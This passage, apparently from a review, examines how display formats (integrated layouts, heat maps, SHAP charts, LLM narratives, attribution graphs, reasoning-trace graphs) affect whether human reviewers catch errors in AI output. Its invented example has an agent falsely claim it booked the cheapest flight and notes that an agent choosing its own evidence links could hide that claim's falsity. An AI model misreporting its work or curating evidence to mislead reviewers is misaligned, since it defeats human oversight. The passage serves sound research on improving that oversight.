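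Closeness may also affect what people learn when they have no reason to combine information. In *Spatial contiguity and incidental learning in multimedia environments*, Paek, Hoffman and Saravanos (2017) told 149 adults that they were testing the usability of a multimedia program. While the adults worked, other information appeared on the screen at various distances, without explanation. A surprise test afterward showed that the distance influenced what they learned. The usual account doesn't explain this result, because the participants weren't trying to match the information to anything. People may be more likely to notice what is near where they are already looking.

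The average learning benefit of integrated layouts is therefore much better established than its cause. A designer can reasonably expect beginners to learn more from complex material when the text is next to the things it describes. But neither the distance between the sources nor readers' ratings of their own effort reliably predicts how much readers will learn, so the designer has to test what people can do with the page.

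## What the two theories predict for a person checking AI output

Most of the people in the layout experiments were students trying to learn. A reviewer has the same limits on working memory but is checking AI output, so the results may carry over only in part.

### From learning to checking

Repetition can be more useful to a reviewer, who has to doubt what is on the page, than to a student, who can usually trust a textbook. The students in the blood-flow experiment probably wasted effort confirming that the words and the picture agreed, but confirming this may be a reviewer's whole task. If an AI system's summary gives a patient's dose as 50 milligrams and the prescription gives 5, only someone who reads both will notice. The redundancy effect should therefore carry over to checking mainly when the two sources can't conflict. If software drew the diagram from the text, for example, a match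 between them shows only that the software worked.

Reviewers also don't have to remember the material for a later test, so if integrated layouts help students partly by helping them remember, reviewers won't get that part of the benefit. Reviewers can often make up for a bad layout by taking longer, so the harm may appear as lost time instead of missed errors. But partial understanding, which earns credit on a test, often isn't enough in review. A reviewer who understands nine-tenths of an action record still fails if they miss an unauthorised payment in the rest.

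A student's answers also show what the student knew. But according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, a record of accept and reject decisions gives no evidence that the reviewer could tell good output from bad. The record looks the same whether the reviewer read the output for an hour or only glanced at it before approving it.

A lesson can be complete in itself, as the blood-flow diagram was, but an AI system's explanation has to be checked against the material it describes. If the system explains that it rejected a loan application because the applicant's income was too low, the reviewer needs the application to find out whether the income figure is right. Any genuine check therefore meets Ayres and Sweller's condition that the reader must need both sources. But unlike students, who will probably do badly on the test if they skip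 one source, reviewers can skip one and still press "accept", and they will usually be right when errors are rare.

### Displays for people who monitor machines

Pilots and control-room operators resemble reviewers more closely than students do, because they have to notice a problem while it is in front of them. In *The Proximity Compatibility Principle*, Wickens and Carswell (1995) propose that the more a task requires someone to combine sources of information (task proximity), the closer together a display should show them (display proximity). A pilot has to combine several readings to judge whether an aircraft is about to stall, so those readings should be close together. To report a single reading, the pilot needs only that one, and nearby readings may get in the way.

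A reviewer has to combine sources to compare step 3 of the restaurant recommendation with the price tiers, but has to concentrate on a single customer review to judge whether it is genuine. The same person may do both within a minute, so a page that integrates everything could help with the comparison and hinder the closer reading.

Under this rule, as in cognitive load theory, closeness helps only when people must combine the sources. The rule also comes from research on how well people perform during a task, which is more relevant to review than a test after a lesson. Wickens and Carswell add that different ways of making displays "close" work through different mental processes, so a result about moving two dials together may not hold for giving them the same colour. The main limitation is that an AI system's explanation usually contains an argument for a conclusion, while instrument readings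 do not.

### Adding a diagram to a probability problem

Other research tested what people do when they have a text and a diagram of the same facts. In a well-known problem, 10 of every 1,000 women who attend a screening have breast cancer. Eight of those 10 test positive, as do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. People are asked how many of the women who test positive have cancer. The answer is 8 out of 103, or about 8 percent, but many people give a much higher figure because they overlook how few women have cancer.

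A diagram can show each woman as a dot and each group as a circle or a colour. The text and the diagram contain the same numbers, so either is enough on its own. Larkin and Simon's account predicts that the diagram will help if it makes the groups easier to compare. The redundancy effect predicts that people given both will do worse than people given only the easier one.

Micallef, Dragicevic and Fekete (2012), in *Assessing the Effect of Visualizations on Bayesian Reasoning through Crowdsourcing*, gave three such problems to 168 people online. One group had only text, and six groups had text with different diagrams. With text alone, 6 percent of answers were exactly right, compared with 7 to 21 percent with diagrams, and the size of people's errors did not differ significantly between formats. A second experiment gave 480 people the cancer problem. The typical answer was wrong by a factor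 of about eight, with or without a diagram, and instructions on where to look in the diagram didn't help. When the researchers removed the numbers from the text, so people had to estimate from the dots, the typical error fell to a factor of about two and a half. Only one of the 120 people in that group gave the exact answer. A diagram used this way might therefore help a reviewer notice a wildly implausible figure but not a small error.

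Two later studies included a group that saw only the diagram, an icon array (a grid with one symbol per person). *The Curious Case of Combining Text and Visualization* (Ottley, Kaszowska and colleagues, 2019) tracked the eyes of 29 people as they solved nine problems each. *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (Bancilhon, Wright and colleagues, 2023) ran two online experiments, with 299 and 152 people, and also measured working memory. The table shows the share of correct answers when people worked without a second task.

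| Experiment | Text | Icon array | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottley and colleagues | 63% | 64% | 68% |
| Bancilhon and colleagues, first | 31.5% | 43.1% | 49.0% |
| Bancilhon and colleagues, second | 21.7% | 47.3% | 42.3% |

The only significant difference is in the last row, between text and the icon array. People did not do significantly worse with both formats than with the icon array alone in any of the experiments, so the redundancy effect did not appear.

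The evidence on memory is mixed. In their first experiment, Bancilhon and colleagues found that people with low working memory capacity made smaller errors with the icon array than with text, while format made no significant difference for people with high capacity. This would make sense if text takes up more memory. But when people also had to remember a pattern of four dots, their accuracy did not fall with any format. If they had been short of memory, the extra task should have made them less accurate, especially with text. The pattern may have been too easy to remember, or some people may have written it down.

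Eye movements suggest that people given both text and an icon array mostly read the text. Their eyes stopped on the text about 68 times per problem and on the array about 33 times. They switched between the two about seven times, and those who answered correctly switched no more often than those who didn't. They were working out answers, not looking for mistakes in them, but a reviewer with the same reading habits could easily miss a disagreement between a diagram and its text.

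### Persuasion and the cost of checking

Larkin and Simon's account and the split-attention effect both concern people who are trying to use the information in front of them, but reviewers may not be trying to. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and accept the AI system's answer without examining it when checking seems to take more effort than it is worth.

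Five studies tested this on 731 people using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI system picked the correct one 80 percent of the time. Some people saw only its answer. Others also saw the path to that exit, either as a line on the maze or as a list of directions beside it, such as "left, up, right". When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall. On medium and large mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers with the line than with the list. The list was no better than the answer alone.

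The split-attention effect would explain this result, since people with the list had to keep their place in two sources. Two other results fit the cost account better. On small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, the line made no difference, but on the largest ones it reduced over-reliance. Raising the bonus for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance, although the display stayed the same. Defenders of cognitive load theory can reply that people who try harder also reread more, which makes up for a limited memory. The bonus result therefore shows that choice matters but doesn't rule out a role for capacity. In a small exploratory study, the line turned blue wherever it continued past a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

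Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only if they help people verify the AI's answer. They compare a good explanation to a certificate in mathematics. Finding a way through a maze may require trying every route, but checking a path someone has drawn takes only as long as following it. They reviewed 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, the person and the AI system together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 clearly produced this result. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known. They also note that a failed check may not show that the answer is wrong. If a path drawn through a maze crosses a wall, another path may still lead to the same exit.

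Explanations can also make people more willing to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), people spent four times as long on an AI system's advice when it came with a written explanation as when it came with none. Yet with the written explanation, people new to AI could hardly tell good advice from bad. They switched from a correct answer to wrong advice almost as often (73 percent) as from a wrong answer to correct advice (77 percent). Diagrams can also persuade people of wrong answers. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts on knowledge graphs trusted wrong answers that came with helpful-looking visualisations. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's steps gave people useful context but could also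 justify over-reliance.

Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) help to separate these explanations. Persuasion should raise c and can leave d′ unchanged, while overload should lower d′. Skipping is harder to identify because it can also lower d′, so it could be mistaken for overload. Suppose reviewers would reject 83 percent of flawed items and 20 percent of sound ones, but start accepting half of all items unread. Their rejection rates fall to 41.5 and 10 percent, d′ drops from 1.80 to 1.07, and c rises from −0.06 to 0.75. To tell skipping from overload, an experimenter also needs to record reading times or vary the reward for being right.

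The content of a display may matter more than whether it uses words or pictures. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, with help from a second AI system. People who saw that system's explanation, verdict and confidence relied on it too much, but people who saw only its search results and quotations did not. The researchers used the AI system's verdicts where it was confident and asked people about the remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences. The combined accuracy was 91.3 percent when people had the evidence and 89.3 percent when they worked unaided, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI system alone. The evidence stopped helping as people gained practice, much as integrated text stops helping experienced learners. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) likewise found that adding suitable outside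 information to a language model's justifications made it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Making checks easier may not be enough if nobody around the reviewer checks. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which workers copied one another's habits. Letting them see when others checked led nearly all of them to check, whereas making checks easier did not reduce the harm from over-reliance. No people took part, so the result depends on how the simulation represents imitation.

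### A worked count

Layout changes how much work the reviewer has to do. In an invented example, an AI agent has arranged a business trip and written a summary with five claims, and its log has 40 entries.

| Claim in the summary | Log entries needed to check it |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent compared fares from four airlines | 6 |
| 2. It booked the cheapest direct flight | 6 and 14 |
| 3. The hotel is within the nightly limit | 1 and 22 |
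| 4. The hotel allows free cancellation | 23 |
| 5. The agent emailed both confirmations to the traveller | 31 and 32 |

Claim 2 is false. Entry 6 lists a direct flight for £189, but entry 14 shows that the agent booked one for £212.

In the separate layout, the summary and the log are in different windows. A reviewer who checks one claim at a time, starting from the top of the log for each, reads 6 + 14 + 22 + 23 + 32 = 97 entries. After finding entry 6 for claim 2, the reviewer has to remember the claim, the £189 fare, what to look for next and their place in the summary. A reviewer who goes through the whole log once reads only 40 entries, but has to start with all five claims in mind and then also remember the hotel limit from entry 1.

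In the linked layout, each claim has a link to every entry it depends on. The reviewer opens eight entries and has to remember at most the claim and one fact from the previous entry. In the integrated layout, the text of those entries appears under each claim, so the reviewer can see £189 and £212 together.

| Layout | Log entries read | Trips from summary to log | Most items to remember while out of sight |
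|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, one claim at a time | 97 | 5 | 4 |
| Separate, whole log once | 40 | 1 | 6 |
| Linked | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Integrated | 8 | 0 | 0 |

These counts are illustrative, since they depend on the invented positions of the entries and assume that a reviewer who returns to the log has forgotten where everything was. Counts of this kind can predict how long people take. In *Spatial Layout of Displayed Information* (1993), a model of the mental operations a task required accounted for 69 percent of the variation in response times. That result doesn't show that such counts predict missed errors.

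The linked layout requires the most trips, so slow links could cancel out much of its advantage. A more serious problem is that the linked and integrated layouts show only entries that someone has connected to a claim. If entry 27 shows that the agent booked a second hotel room by mistake, and the summary doesn't mention it, only a reviewer who reads the rest of the log will find out. Larkin and Simon's list reader had the same difficulty when a rule required something to be absent. If the agent chooses the links itself, it could also link claim 2 to a later search that left out the £189 flight.

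### Predictions that experiments could refute

The cost account and the two theories all predict that reviewers will catch the false claim about the flight more often with the integrated layout than with the separate one. They explain this differently, so they make different predictions about what happens when reviewers have more time or a stronger reason to be careful. A fair test needs enough reviewers, and the same information and AI verdict in every format.

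| Comparison | Prediction for reviewers | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram or prose with equal information | People who know how to read the diagram have a higher d′, or are faster, when it groups the facts a check needs | They are no more accurate and no faster, even on errors visible in one place |
| Separate or integrated sources | Separation lowers d′ when a check combines many facts from both sources | d′ is equal on those checks, with the same time limit |
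| One sufficient source, with or without a repeat | A repeat that cannot disagree with the source lowers d′ or slows people down | People do at least as well with the repeat and take no longer |
| Separate sources, with or without links | Correct links recover much of the benefit of integration | People with links do no better than people without them |
| Time limit or no time limit | Without a limit, careful reviewers make up for a poor layout by taking longer, so accuracy differs less | They take longer, but the gap in accuracy stays as large as under the limit |

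## Words, images or both for explaining a single AI decision

The simplest output to review is a single verdict, such as "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray, with an explanation. Several experiments have given people the same kind of verdict with the explanation in words, in an image or in both. These experiments provide some of the most direct evidence on the predictions in the table above.

### What each format shows

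A written explanation of the pneumonia verdict might read "there is an opacity at the base of the right lung". It names the finding and its location, so a reviewer who can read X-rays knows where to look. But a language model can write such a sentence even when the lung is clear.

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the model's answer. To make one, software can black out a small square of the image, run the model again and record how much the score for that answer changes. It then moves the square and repeats the test until it has covered the whole image. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used squares 20 pixels wide and moved them 10 pixels at a time. The map shows which areas affected the score but not what the model detected there.

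When a decision depends on a table of facts, such as a loan application, designers often use a bar chart of feature weights. The best-known method for calculating the weights is SHAP, which starts from the average prediction and divides the remaining difference among the facts. Suppose a model gives the average applicant a 50 percent chance of approval and gives this applicant 20 percent. If it took into account only this applicant's income, the figure would be 40 percent, and if it took into account only the debts, 45 percent. Income therefore lowers the chance by 10 points if it comes first (from 50 to 40) and by 25 if it comes second (from 45 to 20). SHAP averages the two, which gives income a weight of −17.5. The same calculation gives the debts a weight of −12.5, and the weights account for the whole prediction:

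50 − 17.5 − 12.5 = 20

When there are more facts, SHAP averages each fact's contribution over every order in which the facts could be added. Readers of the chart can quickly see that income has the longest bar, which is the kind of easy inference Larkin and Simon had in mind. But a reviewer can't check the −17.5 against the application, which shows the applicant's income but not how sensitive the model is to it.

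An attribution graph is a diagram of what happened inside a language model. Its points stand for features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can often match to a concept. Its arrows show how strongly each feature influenced other features and the answer.

Text and images don't convey the same information, so if a heat map works better than a sentence, the reason may be that it shows something the sentence leaves out.

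### Doctors reading chest X-rays

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested 85 doctors and medical students, most of them from the United Kingdom and Romania. All had some training in reading chest X-rays, but none was a specialist radiologist. Each person judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI system's advice alone, the advice with a heat map, the advice with a written explanation, and the advice with both. The advice named one finding, which the participant rated as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The same image classifier produced all the advice, though participants believed they were using four different AI systems. The advice was right 70 percent of the time in every condition.

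Three radiologists had already judged the advice and rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. The two judgments sometimes differed. In one case, the system wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs but gave an explanation that the radiologists rated highly. In another, it correctly identified aspiration, in which food or liquid enters the lungs, but explained it badly. Kayser and colleagues call an explanation insightful if it is good and the advice is right, or if it is poor and the advice is wrong. They call the others deceptive.

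Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. Differences appeared when the researchers separated right advice from wrong. With wrong advice, people who had only the text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who had the text and the heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who had only the heat map. When the wrong advice came with a highly rated text, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than with no explanation. But when the advice was right and the explanation was poor, people were most accurate with text alone, by 5.7 points over the combination. People agreed with the advice 67.3 percent of the time with text alone and 63.8 percent on average with the other displays. Text seems to have made them readier to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, which is the pattern a higher criterion would produce.

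The combination of words and images did best when the explanations were insightful. The accuracy figures below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model, and all except the figure for text are calculated from the differences they report.

| Display | Accuracy with insightful explanations | Seconds per X-ray | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 77.3% | 36.0 | 2.98 |
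| Heat map | 79.1% | 39.6 | 3.11 |
| Text | 76.5% | 42.8 | 1.85 |
| Text and heat map | 83.6% | 43.1 | 2.05 |

The study's most encouraging result for showing both words and images is the combination's 7.1-point advantage over text alone. After correction for multiple comparisons, some of the other effects were no longer significant, but the combination still gave a significant boost with insightful explanations.

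A designer can't count on that 7-point gain, because deciding which explanations are insightful requires knowing whether the advice is right, which is what the reviewer is trying to find out. With deceptive explanations, accuracy fell by 4.9 points for heat maps and by 3.9 for the combination, although the second figure narrowly missed statistical significance. The net benefit therefore depends on how often good explanations accompany good advice. Kayser and colleagues chose their cases to cover the range of explanation quality evenly, so the balance could be better or worse in a real hospital.

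Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. They ranked text highest on average and estimated that the system with heat maps was 17 percent less accurate than the one with text, although both gave equally accurate advice. Nurses and doctors in the neonatal unit preferred graphs to written summaries, but their preference was no better a guide to what helped them.

### Why a second source can help

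Judging an X-ray with both a text explanation and a heat map took only 0.3 seconds longer than with the text alone, which was not a significant difference. People's verdicts also followed the quality of the explanation more closely when they could see a heat map. These results don't fit a simple reading of the split-attention effect, which predicts that people do worse with the heat map because they have more to merge. If merging had overloaded them, they should have done worse whether or not the explanation matched the advice.

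But the theory compares two layouts of the same sources, while Kayser and colleagues added a source without varying the layout, so it doesn't really make the simple prediction. People given text alone also already had to combine it with the X-ray. To check a sentence about the base of the right lung, they had to find the place on the X-ray and decide whether anything was there. A heat map that marks the place shortens this search, much as matching colours link a text to a diagram, so the split-attention account would predict that the map helps.

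The map may also have helped by conflicting with the text. If the sentence mentions the right lung and the map highlights the left shoulder, at least one of them is unreliable. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier research in which people were more likely to question an AI system's decision when the visual and written explanations conflicted. In the same research, a wrong image and a wrong text together could doubly mislead people. This fits the expectation that a second source is useful to a reviewer if it can contradict the first, which also explains why deceptive combinations did harm.

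Another possibility is that people distrusted heat maps and became more sceptical whenever they saw one. Scepticism would help them when the AI's advice was wrong and hurt them when it was right, and both happened. But scepticism is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people had the least confidence in the heat map alone, yet the combination beat the heat map alone by 4.5 points when the explanations were insightful.

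An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing three groups. Two would see the same text and map, but one would see the sentence beside the X-ray and the other at the marked spot, which would test layout. The third would see the same text with a map made from a different X-ray, which would show whether people notice a conflict or just become warier.

Other evidence supports the idea that people value having something they can check for themselves. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 people checked facts with advice from an AI system. They overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the advice was right and whether or not they had also seen an explanation. People who said they relied heavily on the system tended to use its explanations more, while those who relied on it less tended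 to use the evidence. These are self-reports, so they don't show that the evidence made anyone more accurate.

### Puzzles in pictures and puzzles in words

Cognitive fit theory suggests that the best format for an explanation depends on the task. Cohen and colleagues tested explanations for two very different kinds of problem with university students who had backgrounds in science and engineering.

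The visual problems were matrices of shapes in which the student had to work out the rule and choose the missing panel from eight options. Five groups of 20 students each solved ten problems, and the AI system answered six of them correctly. Students without help got 24.6 percent right. Those who saw the system's answer got between 53.5 and 60.5 percent right, and adding a heat map, a written explanation or the system's probability for each option made no significant difference. In a smaller experiment with 27 students, seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 percent. Then seeing an explanation left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8 percent, but made the students more confident.

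The verbal problems came from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and required students to reason about a short passage. Each group again had 20 students, and the system was right on six out of ten questions.

| Display with LSAT questions | Accuracy | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
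| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

With the language model's explanations, students accepted more right answers and also corrected more wrong ones, so the explanations can't have worked only by persuasion. Students still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation of a visual puzzle makes readers translate words into positions and shapes, whereas an LSAT question and its explanation are both in words. Another reason, based on Fok and Weld's account of verification, is that a student can compare each step of a written argument with the passage, while a heat map over a puzzle shows which shapes affected the answer but not the rule that is supposed to connect them.

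The experiments can't establish which of these accounts is correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the visual puzzles, and ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the LSAT questions. The heat maps came from a third model, a specialised image network with errors of its own, so even the comparison between text and heat maps on the same puzzles involves two AI systems. No participants saw diagrams of the LSAT arguments, though these might have helped too.

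*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared text and images more directly, in an experiment where people chose meals for someone with diabetes. Of the 108 participants, 18 saw written explanations and 18 saw a visualisation of what the AI system had attended to. The paper contradicts itself on which format improved decisions. The abstract reports a significant gain in accuracy from text, while the results section reports one from the visual explanations (p = 0.018) and later reports no significant gain from them (p = 0.673). Participants rated the system as more reliable after using either format. The study is therefore better evidence about what people think of explanations than about which format helps them decide.

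#### Marks on the words themselves

Designers can also add a visual element to a text by marking the words that influenced the model's decision. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, had five medical experts each classify 200 research articles by type of study, such as a randomised trial. An AI system suggested a type for each article, and the display marked words in the article's summary according to their attention weights, which measure how much the model drew on each word. The marks were a coloured background, darker print or a bar under the word.

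The experts found the bars least helpful, even though research on visualisation ranks length as a more precise way to show a quantity than colour. For systematic reviews, they rated the coloured background 2.58 out of 5 and the bars 1.75. They also reported less mental effort with the background (37.2 out of 100) than with the bars (48.5) or plain text (46.1).

Both kinds of mark are right next to the words, so split attention doesn't explain the difference. Cognitive fit might, because someone skimming a summary needs to find the important words but doesn't need their exact weights. However, the experts gave even the best marks low ratings and reported the least frustration with plain text. They rated the system's probability for its answer above 4 out of 5 whatever the marks looked like. The study had only five experts and didn't compare their accuracy between displays, so it can show only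 which marks they liked.

### Feature charts and written narratives

Bar charts of feature weights are hard to read for people who don't know what a weight is. Clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked the quick overview the bars and colours gave, but several needed the axes explained. One said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Larkin and Simon would have expected readers new to a kind of diagram to have this trouble.

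One remedy is to have a language model turn the weights into prose. Martens and colleagues found in 2025 that general users considered such narratives more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93 percent of cases, according to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). The narratives also greatly improved people's understanding of the model's reasoning but did not affect whether they agreed with its decisions.

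Marusich and colleagues then measured accuracy by asking 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive narrative. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral narrative than with none, and across the narratives their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. The study compared a prediction with a narrative to a prediction without one, so it doesn't show how a narrative would compare with a chart.

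*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result that may have a similar cause. Written explanations increased correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points when the AI system gave one combined piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of input. But the explanations did not significantly change people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Explanations that make people follow all advice more often will raise accuracy whenever the advice is more reliable than their own judgement.

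*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether a narrative is redundant beside the weights it describes, but it used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers. The models had to estimate how far off a forecast of household electricity use was. Given the facts, the SHAP weights and the forecasting model's track record, they chose the right error range 41.7 percent of the time. Adding a narrative of the same information did not change this significantly (39.2 percent). In another task, narratives made them less likely to flag forecasts based on abnormal data. Language models don't have to move their eyes between a chart and a paragraph, so these results are a reason to run the experiment on people but can't replace it.

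### Diagrams of a model's internal features

Heat maps and feature weights describe how an answer depends on the input. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, aims to show the steps between the input and the answer. If someone asks a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, an attribution graph might show features for "Dallas" activating features for "Texas", which support the answer "Austin". This might let a reviewer tell whether the model worked out the answer or reached it by a shortcut.

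*Circuit Tracing* produces such graphs by replacing parts of the model with components that are easier to interpret and are trained to imitate those parts. It then traces how the features in this replacement model influence each other. Because the imitation is approximate, a reviewer can't assume that every arrow corresponds to a step in the original model.

Real graphs are far larger than the Dallas example. Birardi and Paulo note in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that even short prompts produce graphs with thousands of points. Tan, Kabir and colleagues say in *Circuit Oracle* that experts need hours to draw a safety-relevant conclusion from one. Part of the work is finding out what each feature means, usually by reading examples of text that activate it. The reader therefore has to keep looking away from the graph to these examples while remembering where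 the arrows led. This could cancel much of the advantage that Larkin and Simon found in diagrams.

Researchers have tried to automate some of this work. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model sort related features into groups. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals, it found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated both the grouping and the descriptions. These tests measure whether the labels fit the features, and a reviewer could still miss a wrong answer with a well-labelled graph.

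No published experiment appears to have tested whether reviewers catch more errors with an attribution graph than with text or with the answer alone. The existing studies of related displays ask other questions:

- *ConceptViz* (2025) tested a visual tool for exploring features on 12 computer science students, to find out how useful and usable its parts were.
- For *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants spent 30 minutes exploring a table of features from a model that sorts news articles, looking for features associated with its mistakes. The session was open-ended, with no competing display.
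- For *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people tried to name what two features of an image model responded to. This alone took them 25 minutes on average.

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) is closer to a reviewer's task because it studies whether people notice a language model's behaviour drifting during a conversation. According to its title, showing neural activations improves users' calibration, but noticing gradual drift is a different task from finding the error in one answer.

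Concept bottleneck models first detect named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use them to choose an answer. This lets a reviewer see an intermediate step without a graph of thousands of points. An exploratory analysis in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) suggests that wrongly detected concepts can lead people to reject correct answers. Letting people fix the concepts may reduce this problem. Doctors in the study by Kayser and colleagues had a similar difficulty when correct advice came with a poor explanation.

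It is still reasonable to hope that such displays will help. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a dashboard of a model's internals might help users spot errors or warn them when features relevant to safety become active. A reviewer would need much less effort to read such a warning than a full graph, but a test of these warnings would have to count false alarms as well as hits. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this research. A reviewer who sees a plausible path from "Dallas" to "Austin" could become overconfident in the same way as a doctor who reads a plausible sentence about a lung.

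## Reasoning traces shown as text or as graphs

A reasoning trace is usually longer than the explanation of a single verdict, and a step may depend on something the model wrote several paragraphs earlier. In prose, the reviewer has to go back and find it. A graph can connect the two steps with an arrow, which saves the kind of search that Larkin and Simon counted. But language models write their traces as text, so someone has to convert them into graphs, and each stage of the conversion can change what the reviewer sees.

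### From trace to graph

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, illustrate their displays with the problem of finding the area, in square feet, of a bathroom that has 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. The table shows an invented trace that gets the answer wrong. For each step, it lists the premises and a short label for use in a graph.

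| Step | Text of the trace | Premises | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches. | The question | Width: 60 in |
| 2 | The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches. | The question | Length: 120 in |
| 3 | Sixty inches make 5 feet. | Step 1 | Width: 5 ft |
| 4 | I think 120 inches make 12 feet. | Step 2 | Length: 12 ft |
| 5 | So the area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet. | Steps 3 and 4 | Area: 60 sq ft |

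The mistake is in step 4, since 120 inches is 10 feet and the area is 50 square feet. Step 5 multiplies correctly but starts from a wrong number. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) call an error like the one in step 5 an accumulation error, to distinguish it from a mistake in the step itself.

The conversion begins by splitting the trace into steps. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a program that finds step boundaries by looking for words such as "Therefore", "However" and "Finally". On one model's traces, its boundaries agreed with a language model's 91.5 percent of the time. In the tile example, a program that searched for only those three words would put all five steps in one box. In *ReasoningFlow*,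 Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use a language model to split the text instead, sometimes in the middle of a sentence. They treat "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" as two steps, a result and a plan. Box size matters because a reviewer can reject a large box without finding which of its claims is wrong.

The next stage links each step to its premises, which Mukherjee and colleagues define as the smallest set of earlier steps from which someone can verify it. Five steps form ten pairs, and in the tile example four of the pairs are real links: 1 to 3, 2 to 4, 3 to 5 and 4 to 5. Researchers score a program by its precision, the share of its links that are real, and its recall, the share of real links that it finds. A program that joined each step to the next would draw four links and get only 4 to 5 right, for a precision and recall of 25 percent. *Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi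 and colleagues, 2025) draws such a chain for an ordinary trace without branches. The chain gives the reader no more information than numbered steps would, and in the tile example it would wrongly suggest that the bathroom's length follows from its width.

Language models find links much better than that, but they still make mistakes. When Mukherjee and colleagues used GPT-4o, precision was 86 percent and recall 94 percent on school problems. On competition problems, precision fell to 69 percent and recall to 90 percent, so about three in ten arrows started from something that wasn't a premise. Lee and colleagues gave a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, a harder task, in which it also had to classify each link as one of 14 kinds, such as a deduction or a contradiction. Its links scored 0.646 against graphs drawn by people on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. For another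 set of traces, the researchers corrected the model's drafts instead of drawing their own graphs, and the drafts scored 0.869 against the corrected versions. The difference in traces may explain some of the gap, but people may also accept doubtful links once they see them drawn. A reviewer who sees only the finished graph has even less reason to question those links.

A graph can also depend heavily on which model drew it, even if its links are defensible. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026), GPT-5.4 converted 750 traces of medical diagnoses into graphs. Patel, a physician, checked 30 of the graphs and judged 98.4 percent of their 1,783 links correct. But when a second model converted 20 of the traces, its graphs had an average similarity of only 0.593 to the first model's. GPT-5.4 scored 0.825 when it converted a trace twice, and graphs with randomly shuffled labels scored 0.466.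 The similarity score also falls when two models word the same finding differently, so the low score probably exaggerates how much the models' reasoning graphs differed in substance.

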